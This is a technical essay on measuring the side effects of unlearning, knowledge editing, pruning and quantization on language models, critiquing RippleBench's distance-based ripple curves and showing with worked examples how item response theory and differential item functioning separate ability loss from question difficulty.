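# Separating Capability Loss from Question Difficulty When Measuring the Side Effects of Changes to Language Models

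## Testing a model before and after it is changed

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on a very large amount of text. Because that training is expensive, a developer who wants to change a finished model's behaviour usually alters the existing weights instead of starting again. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, call such changes interventions. An intervention may also affect things the developer wanted to leave alone. To check for this, researchers test the model before and after the intervention and compare the scores. A fall in the score depends on the questions as well as on the model.

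### Five kinds of intervention

Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. For instance, a developer worried that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may try to remove what it has learned about dangerous viruses. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that such material often enters through web-scale training data, which developers can only partly filter, so they have to remove the knowledge after training. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can bypass refusals. Unlearning targets the capability itself, though it is unsettled whether current methods remove it or merely hide it. In one widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning, further training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random direction whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject.

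Knowledge editing replaces particular facts in a model. For example, if a country has elected a new president since the model was trained, an editor adjusts the weights so that the model gives the new name. Kolbeinsson and colleagues made edits in batches of fifty and scored them on whether the model gave the new answer, whether it still did so when the question was reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

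Pruning and quantization reduce the computing resources needed to run a model. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested it on between 25 and 75 percent of them. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. The same researchers reduced the precision from 16 bits per weight to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, the last of which can represent only four values.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen body of text, for example to make a general model better at answering legal questions. It overlaps with unlearning and editing, which developers often do by fine-tuning.

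A side effect is a change in the model's performance outside what the intervention was meant to change. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that loses knowledge of virology and then does worse on allergies. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a side effect of fine-tuning. In two unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, a model is first fine-tuned on the material it will later have to unlearn (in TOFU, facts about invented authors). After this step, the models were substantially worse at following instructions, which the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. Pruning and quantization don't target any subject, so every loss of accuracy they cause is a side effect.

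### Forget sets, retain sets and a subtraction

Researchers who study unlearning usually divide the world in two. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set holds what it should keep. Both terms have a double use. During training they refer to two bodies of text, and Fan and colleagues write the task as minimizing

ℓ_f + λℓ_r

where ℓ_f is a penalty for failing to forget the first text, ℓ_r is a penalty for doing badly on the second, and λ sets how heavily retention counts. During testing the same two terms refer to sets of questions. For hazardous biology the forget questions usually come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test, and the retain questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges over many academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25 percent.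 The ideal result is therefore a WMDP score of 25 percent and an MMLU score that has not moved.

Researchers then report two differences, one for the forget questions and one for the retain questions. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), a method called gradient difference lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, by 6.3 points on the forget questions and 1.5 points on the retain questions. Another method, negative preference optimization, lowered the two scores by 22.9 and 15.8 points. These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, but they can be subtracted just as accuracy scores can. From these differences, the first method appears selective, and the second appears thorough but destructive.

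This reading can go wrong in several ways. The "before" model may be a poor baseline. If fine-tuning has already damaged it, as in TOFU and MUSE, the comparison misses that damage, which is partly why Fan and colleagues preferred WMDP. The retain set is also much too small. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that it should represent every fact disjoint from the target, a set that nobody can write down. Rinberg and colleagues add that forget and retain questions typically come from entirely different sources, with no stated relation between their subjects, so effects on the subjects in between go unmeasured. Their benchmark, RippleBench, covers those subjects with questions graded by topic distance, meaning how far a question's subject lies from the target.

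Even with better coverage of topics, subtracting the score after a change from the score before it can mislead, because two sets of questions with the same starting average can respond differently to the same loss of knowledge. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Llama-3.1-8B started with nearly equal scores, 49.8 percent on the forget questions and 50.2 percent on the retain questions. On either set, the model may have had roughly an even chance of answering each question correctly, or it may have been almost certain to get half of them right and the other half wrong. A modest loss of knowledge would lower the average a good deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

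### Items, ability and difficulty

To tell such cases apart, we have to look at individual questions. In psychometrics, the statistical study of mental tests, a question together with its answer options and scoring rule is called an item. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) fitted IRT models to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks, treating each language model as a test-taker. The paper argues that accuracy treats all items equally, whereas an ability estimate accounts for their characteristics. For example, a score of 60% indicates more ability on a hard test than on an easy one.

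The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability P of a correct answer as

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, so we can subtract one from the other, and the logistic function σ turns the difference into the probability of a correct answer. When ability equals difficulty, this probability is one half. The difference θ − b is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, or logit. A test-taker one logit above an item has odds of about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73.

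Items differ in more than difficulty. On some, the chance of success climbs steeply as ability rises, while on others a strong test-taker does little better than a weak one. The two-parameter model allows for this with a discrimination a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

A low value of a often signals a defect, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys.

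Neither formula allows for guessing. Under both of them a sufficiently weak test-taker is almost sure to fail, which is false of a multiple-choice test. The three-parameter model adds a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

When a question has four options, the obvious floor for the probability of a correct answer is 1/4, the rate expected from random guessing. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used that value in the first stage of an analysis of 114 models. They then estimated a separate floor for each item, because an attractive wrong option can make weak models score below chance. They also added an upper limit on the probability, because even a very able model misses some items, usually because the answer key is wrong.

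Suppose a model of ability θ = 1 answers a four-option item with discrimination a = 1.2, difficulty b = 0.5 and guessing floor c = 0.25. Its ability exceeds the difficulty by 0.5, and multiplying by the discrimination gives 0.6. Since σ(0.6) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.646, the probability of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.646, or about 0.73. If the model's ability equalled the difficulty, θ = 0.5, the probability would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is halfway between the guessing floor and certainty, (1 + c)/2. The difficulty b is therefore the ability that gives an even chance of a correct answer only if guessing is ignored.

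The zero point of the ability and difficulty scale is arbitrary. As Land and Bikel note, adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 1 can be interpreted only if we know which models and items define the scale. The difficulty b also differs from the older measure of difficulty, the proportion of test-takers who answer correctly, which depends on who took the test. If that proportion drops from 70 to 60 percent after an intervention, those particular items may have become harder or the model may have become weaker in general, and we can't tell which from the proportion alone.

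### A weaker group or a harder question

Educational testers face the same ambiguity when they compare groups of people. Suppose that men and women take the same test and the men score higher on some item. The groups may differ in the overall ability that the test measures, which testers call impact, or the item may be harder for women than for men of the same ability, which they call differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, defines DIF as people "of approximately equal knowledge and skill in different groups" performing in substantially different ways on a question. In the notation above, an item shows DIF if P differs between the groups at the same θ.

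Two groups can differ in average score without any item showing DIF, and the reverse is also possible. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF for biology education researchers, analyzes a 20-item test of how well undergraduates understand homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. The 246 men averaged 12.70 correct answers and the 405 women 11.92, a statistically significant gap, but three statistical tests found no DIF in any item. Men and women of equal ability had about the same chance of answering each question correctly, and the tutorial attributes the gap to a real difference in understanding. That conclusion is a little stronger than the data allow, because both groups fell short of the 500 people usually recommended for the three-parameter model and the analysis could have missed small amounts of DIF.

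The tutorial's second example simulates 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose total scores have exactly the same distribution, with an average of 11.60. The simulation gave two of the twenty items different properties for men and women. All three methods found both items, though a comparison of total scores would show no difference between the groups.

DIF does not by itself make a question unfair. In Zieky's example, women taking a licensing test for nurses may find a question on breast cancer easier than equally able men do, but the question is still fair if every nurse ought to know the answer. Zieky also describes a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few on geometry. Matching people by total score on this test matches them mainly on algebra, so if one group is weaker at geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF although nothing is wrong with them. A model that has lost one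 topic through an intervention and kept the rest is much like that group.

The same comparison can therefore be made with the original models as one group and the changed models as the other. Quantization that weakens a model evenly would appear as a lower θ, with the difficulty of every item unchanged. If unlearning virology also removed knowledge of allergies, the allergy items would be harder than the model's remaining ability predicts, which is DIF. Test developers usually treat DIF as a flaw to find and fix, but here it may be the damage the researcher wants to measure.

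Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone how much of a fall in its score comes from lost capability and how much comes from questions becoming harder for it. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that lowering a whole group's ability has the same effect on its answers as making every item harder for that group by a corresponding amount. To separate the two, an analyst has to make an assumption, usually that certain items, called anchor items, work identically in both groups. For a changed model, this means finding questions that the intervention did not affect, but identifying those questions is part of what the researcher is trying to do.

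A model whose accuracy falls more on one topic than on another has not necessarily lost more ability on the first. Suppose accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent on one topic and from 28 to 25 percent on another, both tested with four-option questions. The model is now at chance on the second topic, so it may have had only three points to lose. The sizes of the two falls could also depend on who or what wrote the questions, or on how the answers were scored. Item response theory and DIF analysis offer a way to separate these influences from a loss of ability, but searches up to December 2026 found no published study that applies them to the side effects of unlearning.

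## How loss is measured by distance from the target topic

Rinberg and colleagues use the graded questions of RippleBench to draw a ripple curve, which plots average accuracy loss against topic distance. The curve shows how far the loss of knowledge spreads only if the distances are meaningful and questions at different distances are comparable.

### From 1,273 questions to 352,961

A language model labels each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP with its topic. For example, a question about how anthrax toxin forms gets the topic *Bacillus anthracis*. Many questions share a topic, so this step produces 584 seed topics.

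For each seed topic, a search system called WikiRAG retrieves the 1,000 most similar articles from a copy of the English Wikipedia. It uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. An article's topic distance is its rank in the search results, with the seed topic at 0 and its nearest neighbour at 1. For *Influenza B virus*, the first ten ranks include other flu viruses, ranks 50 to 100 include *Rhinovirus*, ranks 250 to 500 include *Herd immunity*, and ranks beyond 500 include articles such as *Lists of films*.

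A language model then extracts factual statements from each article, and another turns them into five questions with four options each. This gives 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. The original model and the changed model both answer the questions, and the researchers subtract one model's accuracy from the other's.

Rinberg and colleagues call the loss on a single concept the knowledge-delta. For an original model M, a changed model M′ and a concept c, it is

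Δ(c) = U(M, c) − U(M′, c)

where U is any measure of performance, here the share of questions about c that the model answers correctly. The ripple effect of an intervention aimed at a target t is a function of the distance x:

R(x) = the average of Δ(c) over all concepts c with d(t, c) = x

where d is the topic distance. As a constructed example, suppose the original model answers four of the five questions on *Rhinovirus* correctly and the changed model answers three. The knowledge-delta is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A single article can only show losses in steps of 20 points, so the curve depends on averaging over many articles. RippleBench has roughly 2,700 questions at each distance, enough to bring the sampling error of an accuracy down to about one percentage point if the questions are independent.

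The definition doesn't specify what a good curve looks like. Rinberg and colleagues expect most people to want a large loss close to the target and a small loss far from it, but they don't prescribe a shape in between.

### The curves for eight unlearning methods

All eight methods lowered the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct near the target. The largest falls, more than 25 percent relative to the original model, came from gradient difference and from tamper attack resistance, which also trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. Both methods left the model well below its original accuracy at every distance. Representation rerouting, which diverts the model's internal activity on unwanted topics in unrelated directions, lowered accuracy less near the target and hardly at all far from it. The loss generally shrank with distance, although some remained beyond rank 50.

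The researchers also had eight checkpoints, or saved stages, from each method's training run. Under representation misdirection, accuracy fell steadily. Under erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains a model to imitate one that is ignorant of the subject, it fell early and then partly recovered. Under gradient difference, it fell sharply and then partly recovered. The methods that removed the most near the target also tended to do the most damage at ranks 1, 50 and 500. A method can therefore look more selective than another because its developers stopped it earlier, and a fair comparison would match the methods on how much they removed from the target.

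To see whether the curves depend on the model, Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM evaluation on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a quantized Yi-34B, and the representation misdirection evaluation on Zephyr-7B. The ELM curves were nearly identical across all four model families, which suggested to them that the curve depends on the unlearning method and not on the base model. But all four families answered the same questions, so we would also expect similar curves if part of the shape came from the questions. There is some sign of this on Llama3, where accuracies under the different unlearning methods rise and fall at the same distances, and the researchers attribute these fluctuations to the evaluation set. A second set of questions, written independently about the same articles, would help show how much of the shape is due to the method.

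Rinberg and colleagues have changed their interpretation of the curve as their dataset has grown. In an early draft with 9,888 unique topics, they concluded that the damage followed the simple label "Is WMDP Topic" more closely than any continuous distance, with sharp breaks rather than smooth gradients. In a later conference abstract, they counted 12,895 topics and described losses on "topics increasingly distant" from the target. In the current version, which has more than five times as many topics, they emphasise gradual recovery. A sharp break and a gradual recovery can coexist, and part of the break may come from the difference between WMDP's own questions and machine-written ones.

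### What a rank of 400 means

How closely an article at a given rank relates to the seed topic depends on how many articles Wikipedia has on the subject. *Influenza* has so many neighbours that an article at rank 400 may still be closely related to it. For the *Hadza people of Tanzania*, Rinberg and colleagues find that articles may already be drifting off topic by rank 50. The curve pools all the seed topics, so each point mixes articles close to their seed with articles that have little to do with it.

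Words with more than one meaning cause a different problem. Agent Orange is a herbicide the US military used, but also a punk band, and the article closest to it in WikiRAG is about an album. *Blood orange* and *Orange (colour)* are among the seven closest. Other failures are harder to explain. One WMDP question had the topic *Aerosol science*, whose nearest articles included *Vector database* and *Vaghela dynasty*. In the researchers' manual review, such surprising matches made up fewer than 1 percent of cases.

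An alternative to rank is the similarity score that determines the ranks, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Rinberg and colleagues plot their main result against both measures. In both plots, the methods keep the same order and accuracy recovers with distance, but rank exaggerates small differences near the target.

Cosine similarity does not depend on how crowded a subject is, but its values are also hard to interpret. WikiRAG's vectors come from BAAI's *bge-base-en* (2023), an embedding model whose scores lie roughly between 0.6 and 1. Two unrelated texts can therefore score 0.65, which looks like moderate similarity. BAAI advises users to rely on the order of the scores rather than their absolute values, which is an argument for going back to ranks. The model also accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words)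 at a time, so unless WikiRAG splits long articles, their vectors reflect only the opening paragraphs.

People can roughly check WikiRAG's ordering. Rinberg and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two neighbours was more closely related to a seed topic. When one neighbour came from the first ten ranks and the other from far down the list, the workers agreed with WikiRAG 85 to 97 percent of the time. When both were distant, for example one from ranks 100 to 250 and one from ranks 500 to 1,000, agreement fell to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance. The researchers recommend comparing broad bands of distance instead of individual ranks. Even broad bands may mean little at the far end of the list, where the workers could not tell them apart.

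Another difficulty is that the same question can count at several distances. An article can be the third neighbour of one seed topic and the seven-hundredth of another, and RippleBench counts its questions at both distances. Beyond distance 0, the curve uses 2,727,494 question-instances, an average of between seven and eight per question. Rinberg and colleagues considered keeping only the smallest distance for each article but chose the simpler procedure of counting them all.

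The smallest distance would be better for most purposes. The unlearning methods target hazardous biology as a whole, so an article close to any seed topic is close to the target. Suppose half the articles at rank 500 of some seed are also within rank 20 of another. If these lose 12 points of accuracy and the other half lose 2, the curve shows a loss of 7 points at distance 500, although the articles distant from every seed lost only 2. This duplication makes distant damage look larger and the curve look flatter. The points on the curve are also not independent, because the same questions contribute to several of them.

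### Closeness inside the model

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) found that damage falls with distance, as it does in RippleBench. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects, drew 100 small forget sets from them and unlearned each set separately. They then tested the set itself, other passages on the same subject and passages on the other nine subjects. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on the other subjects. The last two differ by only 0.7 points. The difference is much clearer in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, which rose 3.49-fold on the same subject and 2.31-fold on the others. How steeply damage appears to fall with distance therefore depends on the measure used.

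Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. The strongest predictor among 80 features of the texts was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the test set. Predictions based only on this distance and a few closely related measures had a rank correlation with the actual damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent and 0.35 for negative preference optimization. Using the full set of features raised these correlations to 0.54 and 0.56, but made no difference for a third method. Features such as text length and the ratio of word counts also contributed. If test passages at different distances also differ in length or vocabulary, a curve of damage against distance alone will partly reflect those differences.

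An embedding model made by someone else may not organise subjects in the way the changed model does. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, measured closeness in the changed model's own internal representations, using image classifiers and simple mathematical models. In linear regression, they deleted one training example x_f by gradient ascent and derived the extra error this causes on an example x_q that should stay. To leading order it is proportional to

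⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

the square of the inner product of the two examples' vectors. An example at right angles to the deleted one suffers no extra error at this order, and one that points the same way suffers the most. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models: after unlearning, answers changed more on retained examples whose internal representations lay closer to the forget set.

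Dolgova and Stich also used a different baseline, comparing each unlearned classifier with one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. RippleBench compares the changed model with the original, so its curves include losses that even perfect unlearning would cause. For example, a model trained without any virology might well do worse on questions about allergies. This problem is hard to fix because retraining a large language model for each target would be far too expensive.

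The wording of a prompt can matter as well as the topic of the question. In an example from *RA²* (2026), a model unlearned by representation misdirection correctly names chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but fails when the same question follows a preface containing terms such as "biosecurity". No measure of distance between topics would detect this, because the topic of the question has not changed.

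Some damage may also lie far from the target by any measure. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, trained a language model to write questions that unlearned models would answer badly, rewarding it for each failure. On questions apparently unrelated to the forget set, 98.7 percent of the unlearned models' responses got the lowest possible grade, although the original model could answer them. Ko and colleagues kept only questions on which the search had already found a failure, so this figure doesn't estimate how often unrelated knowledge disappears. It does show that such failures exist, and an average over thousands of questions at rank 700 could easily miss them.

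### Logical relations in place of similarity

Research on knowledge editing began with a different idea of closeness. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues, introduced the RippleEdits benchmark, which defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of other facts that must change if the new fact is true. For example, if an edit places Rome in France, the country of the Colosseum must change too. The benchmark covers facts within two steps of the edited fact in a network of entities and relations.

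Four of its six criteria test whether these consequences follow. Logical generalization covers facts that the edit implies. For example, if an edit gives a man a new brother, he is also that brother's brother. Two compositionality criteria require the model to combine the edited fact with another fact, and subject aliasing tests whether the edit holds under the subject's other names. The remaining two criteria, preservation and relation specificity, test whether the model retains facts that the edit should not change. If an edit adds a sibling to the musician Prince, preservation requires that his other siblings stay the same, and relation specificity requires that his mother does. Failing any of the first four criteria means the model has changed too little, so only failures on the last two are side effects in the sense used here.

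Two topics can be close in meaning without being logically related. Flu vaccines and COVID vaccines are close in meaning, as Rinberg and colleagues note, but no formal relation connects them. The logical approach specifies which facts should change and which should not, whereas a ripple curve shows only how much accuracy fell. But the logical approach is laborious. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules and sentence templates by hand for 54 relations, and a target like virology cannot be reduced to a list of such facts. RippleEdits also covers only facts closely related to the edit. Changing a model's answer about the capital of France should not change its answer about the population of Poland, but the benchmark does not test this.

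In early tests of the editing method ROME on the model GPT-J, edits to popular subjects carried over to the subject's other names 98.6 percent of the time but to logically implied facts only 5.5 percent of the time. For randomly chosen subjects, edits carried over to implied facts 53.8 percent of the time. Newer methods have improved mainly on keeping old facts. *SUIT* (2025) reports relation specificity of 0.500 for its own method and 0.597 for the recent AlphaEdit, compared with 0.220 for the older MEMIT. All three scored zero on one of the compositionality criteria.

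Research on editing has since returned to similarity. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes some work that measures closeness by embeddings and other work that uses gradient similarity, the extent to which two facts require the same weight changes. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) separates wanted ripple effects from unwanted ones. Unwanted changes were more frequent the closer a preserved fact was to the edit in the edited layer. Wanted changes were more common at moderate closeness, but very strong closeness could reduce them. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, so something else about the facts could be responsible.

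Cohen and colleagues scored a model only on questions it had answered correctly before the edit, so a question that was always too hard cannot count as a loss. RippleBench lacks this precaution against differences in difficulty. However, the filter means that models are tested on different sets of questions. Between 29 and 94 percent of the questions remained after filtering, depending on the model and the type of fact, and stronger models are left with harder questions. The filter also does not distinguish lucky or barely correct answers from secure ones.

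### Whether the questions are equally hard at every distance

The accuracy a model loses depends partly on how difficult the questions are, so if difficulty varied with distance from the target, the ripple curve would reflect that variation as well as the loss of knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues argue that difficulty does not depend on distance. Their evidence is another experiment on Mechanical Turk, in which workers answered RippleBench questions from eight ranges of distance. Only half the questions came with the facts the language model had used to write them.

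On the specialist biology questions, workers got 75.8 percent right with the facts and 47.6 percent without them. This gap is good evidence that the facts contain the answers and that most of the questions are not trivial. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully with distance in either condition, and the researchers concluded that difficulty depends on a topic's familiarity rather than its distance from the seed.

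The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. It had 250 questions with three workers each, or 750 responses, spread over eight ranges and two conditions. That leaves about 47 responses per cell. At 47.6 percent correct, the standard error of one cell is

√(0.476 × 0.524 / 47) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 points. For the difference between two ranges it is about 10 points, so a real difference of 15 points could easily pass unnoticed. Fitting a single straight trend through all eight ranges is more sensitive, but the estimated change from the nearest range to the farthest would still have a standard error of about 8 points without the facts, or 5 if we pool both conditions. These figures treat every response as independent. In fact three workers answered each question, so a cell contains only about 16 different questions, and the true uncertainty is larger.

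The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Many RippleBench topics are too specialised for ordinary workers (one is *Polyvinylpyrrolidone*), so the researchers had a language model rate each question as easy, medium or hard and showed the workers only the easy ones. Suppose 60 percent of the questions near the target were hard, but only 20 percent of those far away. The workers would still see only easy questions, so their accuracy could be the same at every distance even though the full set was harder near the target. Comparing the share of questions rated easy at each distance, before discarding the rest, would be more informative.

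Rinberg and colleagues repeated the experiment on unfiltered questions that they generated from 100 familiar topics, such as *Photosynthesis*, and again saw no trend. However, they tested the unlearned models on different questions.

Difficulty for people may differ from difficulty for language models. When workers were not given the facts, they chose "I don't know" about a quarter of the time, presumably because they had never come across the subject. A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of Wikipedia, so questions about an obscure article may be much less difficult for it, or difficult for different reasons. When workers were given the facts, the questions mainly tested their reading, whereas the models had to answer from memory.

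Llama3's accuracy before unlearning is better evidence. It was consistently high at all distances, which rules out a large trend in average difficulty for that model. But the mix of easy and hard questions could still vary with distance without changing the average.

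## Why equal losses of ability give unequal losses of accuracy

A model can become weaker by the same amount on every question and still lose much more accuracy on some questions than on others. Under the two-parameter model, an intervention that lowers ability from θ to θ′ reduces the chance of a correct answer to an item by

L(b) = σ(a(θ − b)) − σ(a(θ′ − b)).

The loss of accuracy depends on the item's difficulty b as well as on the two abilities. As a constructed example, let a = 1 and let ability fall from 1 to 0.5. On an easy item with b = −2, the chance of success falls from σ(3) = 0.953 to σ(2.5) = 0.924, a loss of 2.8 points. On an item with b = 0.75, it falls from σ(0.25) = 0.562 to σ(−0.25) = 0.438, a loss of 12.4 points. Ability falls by half a logit in both cases, but accuracy falls more than four times as much on the second item.

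The difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The loss is largest when the difficulty lies halfway between the old ability and the new one. For a small drop δ = θ − θ′, it is approximately

L ≈ aδ · p(1 − p)

where p is the original chance of a correct answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an item the model gets right half the time, and less than 0.05 for one it gets right 95 percent of the time. Discrimination exaggerates the contrast. With a = 2 instead of 1, the same drop in ability costs 24.5 points on the item at 0.75 and only 0.4 points on the item at −2.

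### Floors, ceilings and percentages

Accuracy falls little on very easy questions, because the model still answers nearly all of them correctly after the intervention (a ceiling effect). It also falls little on very hard questions, because the model had little accuracy to lose (a floor effect). Guessing raises the floor to c, the chance of guessing correctly, and multiplies every loss by 1 − c, which is 0.75 for questions with four options. Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling and shrink the losses further.

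Researchers often report the loss as a percentage of the original accuracy, which seems to adjust for different starting points. The hypothetical figures below all use the same half-logit drop, with a = 1.

| Difficulty b | Accuracy without guessing | Loss in points | Loss in percent | Loss in points, four options | Loss in percent, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95.3 → 92.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
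| 0.75 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 12.4 | 22.1 | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 4.7 → 2.9 | 1.8 | 38.2 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Without guessing, the percentage loss always rises with difficulty, towards a limit of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. With guessing, it rises and then falls. Neither column shows that the model lost the same amount of ability on all three items.

Subtracting the guessing rate first removes the accuracy floor but does not solve the problem. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 76 quantized configurations, then reports the percentage of the remaining accuracy that each one retained. Like the percentages in the fourth column, this measure makes the same damage look worse on harder tasks.

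Losses of ability are also hard to measure when accuracy is close to chance. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent on one topic and from 28 to 26 percent on another, and that all the questions within a topic are equally hard. After allowing for guessing, the first fall is a drop of 0.6 logits and the second a drop of 1.1, so the smaller fall in accuracy would represent the larger loss of ability. But with 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy of 26 percent is 1.4 points, so the second fall could also be noise. If accuracy had fallen to 25 percent, no finite estimate of the loss would be possible. Close to chance, we need either very many questions or easier ones.

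### What earlier compression studies meant by uniform damage

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* whether pruning and quantization damage all classes of image equally. They defined damage as uniform if accuracy on every class falls by the same proportion as overall accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, pruning half the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.68 to 75.87 percent, but 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Pruning 90 percent raised that number to 637.

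An equal loss of ability would also fail to meet this definition. If every class lost 0.3 logits, a class at 95 percent would fall to 93.4 and a class at 60 percent would fall to 52.6. The first would keep 98 percent of its accuracy and the second only 88 percent. Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which pruned and unpruned models usually disagreed. The unpruned model classified only 39.81 percent of these correctly, compared with 76.75 percent of the whole test set. Much of the damage therefore occurred on harder images, as the formula predicts.

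They concluded that quantization spreads its damage more evenly than heavy pruning does. Their table supports this less clearly when the two methods lose the same overall accuracy. Pruning 30 percent of the weights and one form of 8-bit quantization both left accuracy at 76.46 percent, but the pruning affected 68 classes and the quantization affected 119.

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, found that removing small weights from language models hurts difficult tasks more, and that the damage grows steadily with difficulty. They measured the damage as a percentage of the unpruned model's score. In one experiment, they made the questions harder by raising the number of answer options from two to four, which also lowers the guessing rate from 50 to 25 percent. Suppose a model's ability starts one logit above an item's difficulty and drops by half a logit. This same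 loss of ability lowers accuracy by 6.3 percent of its starting value with two options and by 10.2 percent with four.

This arithmetic may not explain the whole result. An equal loss of ability would produce the same steady pattern whatever caused the loss, but Yin and colleagues did not find that pattern under quantization. This difference matters only if quantization lowered ability enough to measure.

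### Equal starting accuracy is not enough

Two sets of questions with the same starting accuracy can still lose different amounts of accuracy, because the model's chances of answering individual questions correctly may be spread differently. Suppose the original model has a 75 percent chance on every question in one set. In another set, it has a 99 percent chance on half the questions and a 51 percent chance on the rest, so the average is again 75. After a drop of one logit on every question, the first set loses 22.5 points. In the second, the easy half loses 1.7 points and the borderline half loses 23.3, for an average of 12.5.

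The approximation L ≈ aδp(1 − p) explains the gap. If m is the average chance over a set of questions, then

average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − Var(p).

Question sets with the same starting accuracy have the same m, but they can still differ in the variance Var(p). For the same loss of ability, the model loses less accuracy on a set with more questions that it is sure to get right or sure to get wrong.

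RippleBench's questions may therefore differ in sensitivity at different distances, even though its baseline is flat. If the questions near the target resembled the first set and those far away resembled the second, a uniform loss of one logit would produce a ripple curve that falls from 22.5 points to 12.5, as if the damage faded with distance. If the two sets were exchanged, a real decline in damage could disappear from the curve, because losing one logit near the target and losing 0.59 logits far away would both lower accuracy by 12.5 points. This effect may contribute little to the real curves, but a flat baseline isn't enough to rule it out.

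Running the original model repeatedly on the same questions can show how widely their difficulty is spread. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct ten times, with some randomness in its word choice, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. A test can therefore contain a large share of questions that a modest loss of ability would hardly affect. Running the original model ten times on the questions at each distance would show whether that share varies along the ripple curve.

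There is also direct evidence that most changed answers are on borderline questions. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3 percent of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86 percent of the answers that changed under one 4-bit format and all of those that changed under one 8-bit format. The 4-bit format still changed 11 answers among the 18,125 questions on which the original model was at least 90 percent confident.

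### Keeping only the questions the model got right

Cohen and colleagues keep only the questions that the original model answered correctly, which introduces regression to the mean. Some of those correct answers were lucky and won't all be repeated on the next test, so even an unchanged model will appear to get worse.

In Kübler and colleagues' data, for example, an unmodified Llama model answered 2,261 of 5,000 hard mathematics problems correctly. When they ran the same command again, the model missed 162 of those, an apparent loss of 7.2 points. It also solved 166 problems it had previously missed, so its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 45.22 to 45.30 percent. Anyone who had kept only the problems solved in the first run would have reported damage to a model that had not changed.

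If repeated answers are independent, a set of questions that the model always has a 75 percent chance of answering correctly will lose 25 points in this way, and a set with a 95 percent chance will lose 5. The false loss therefore depends on difficulty, the influence the filter was meant to remove.

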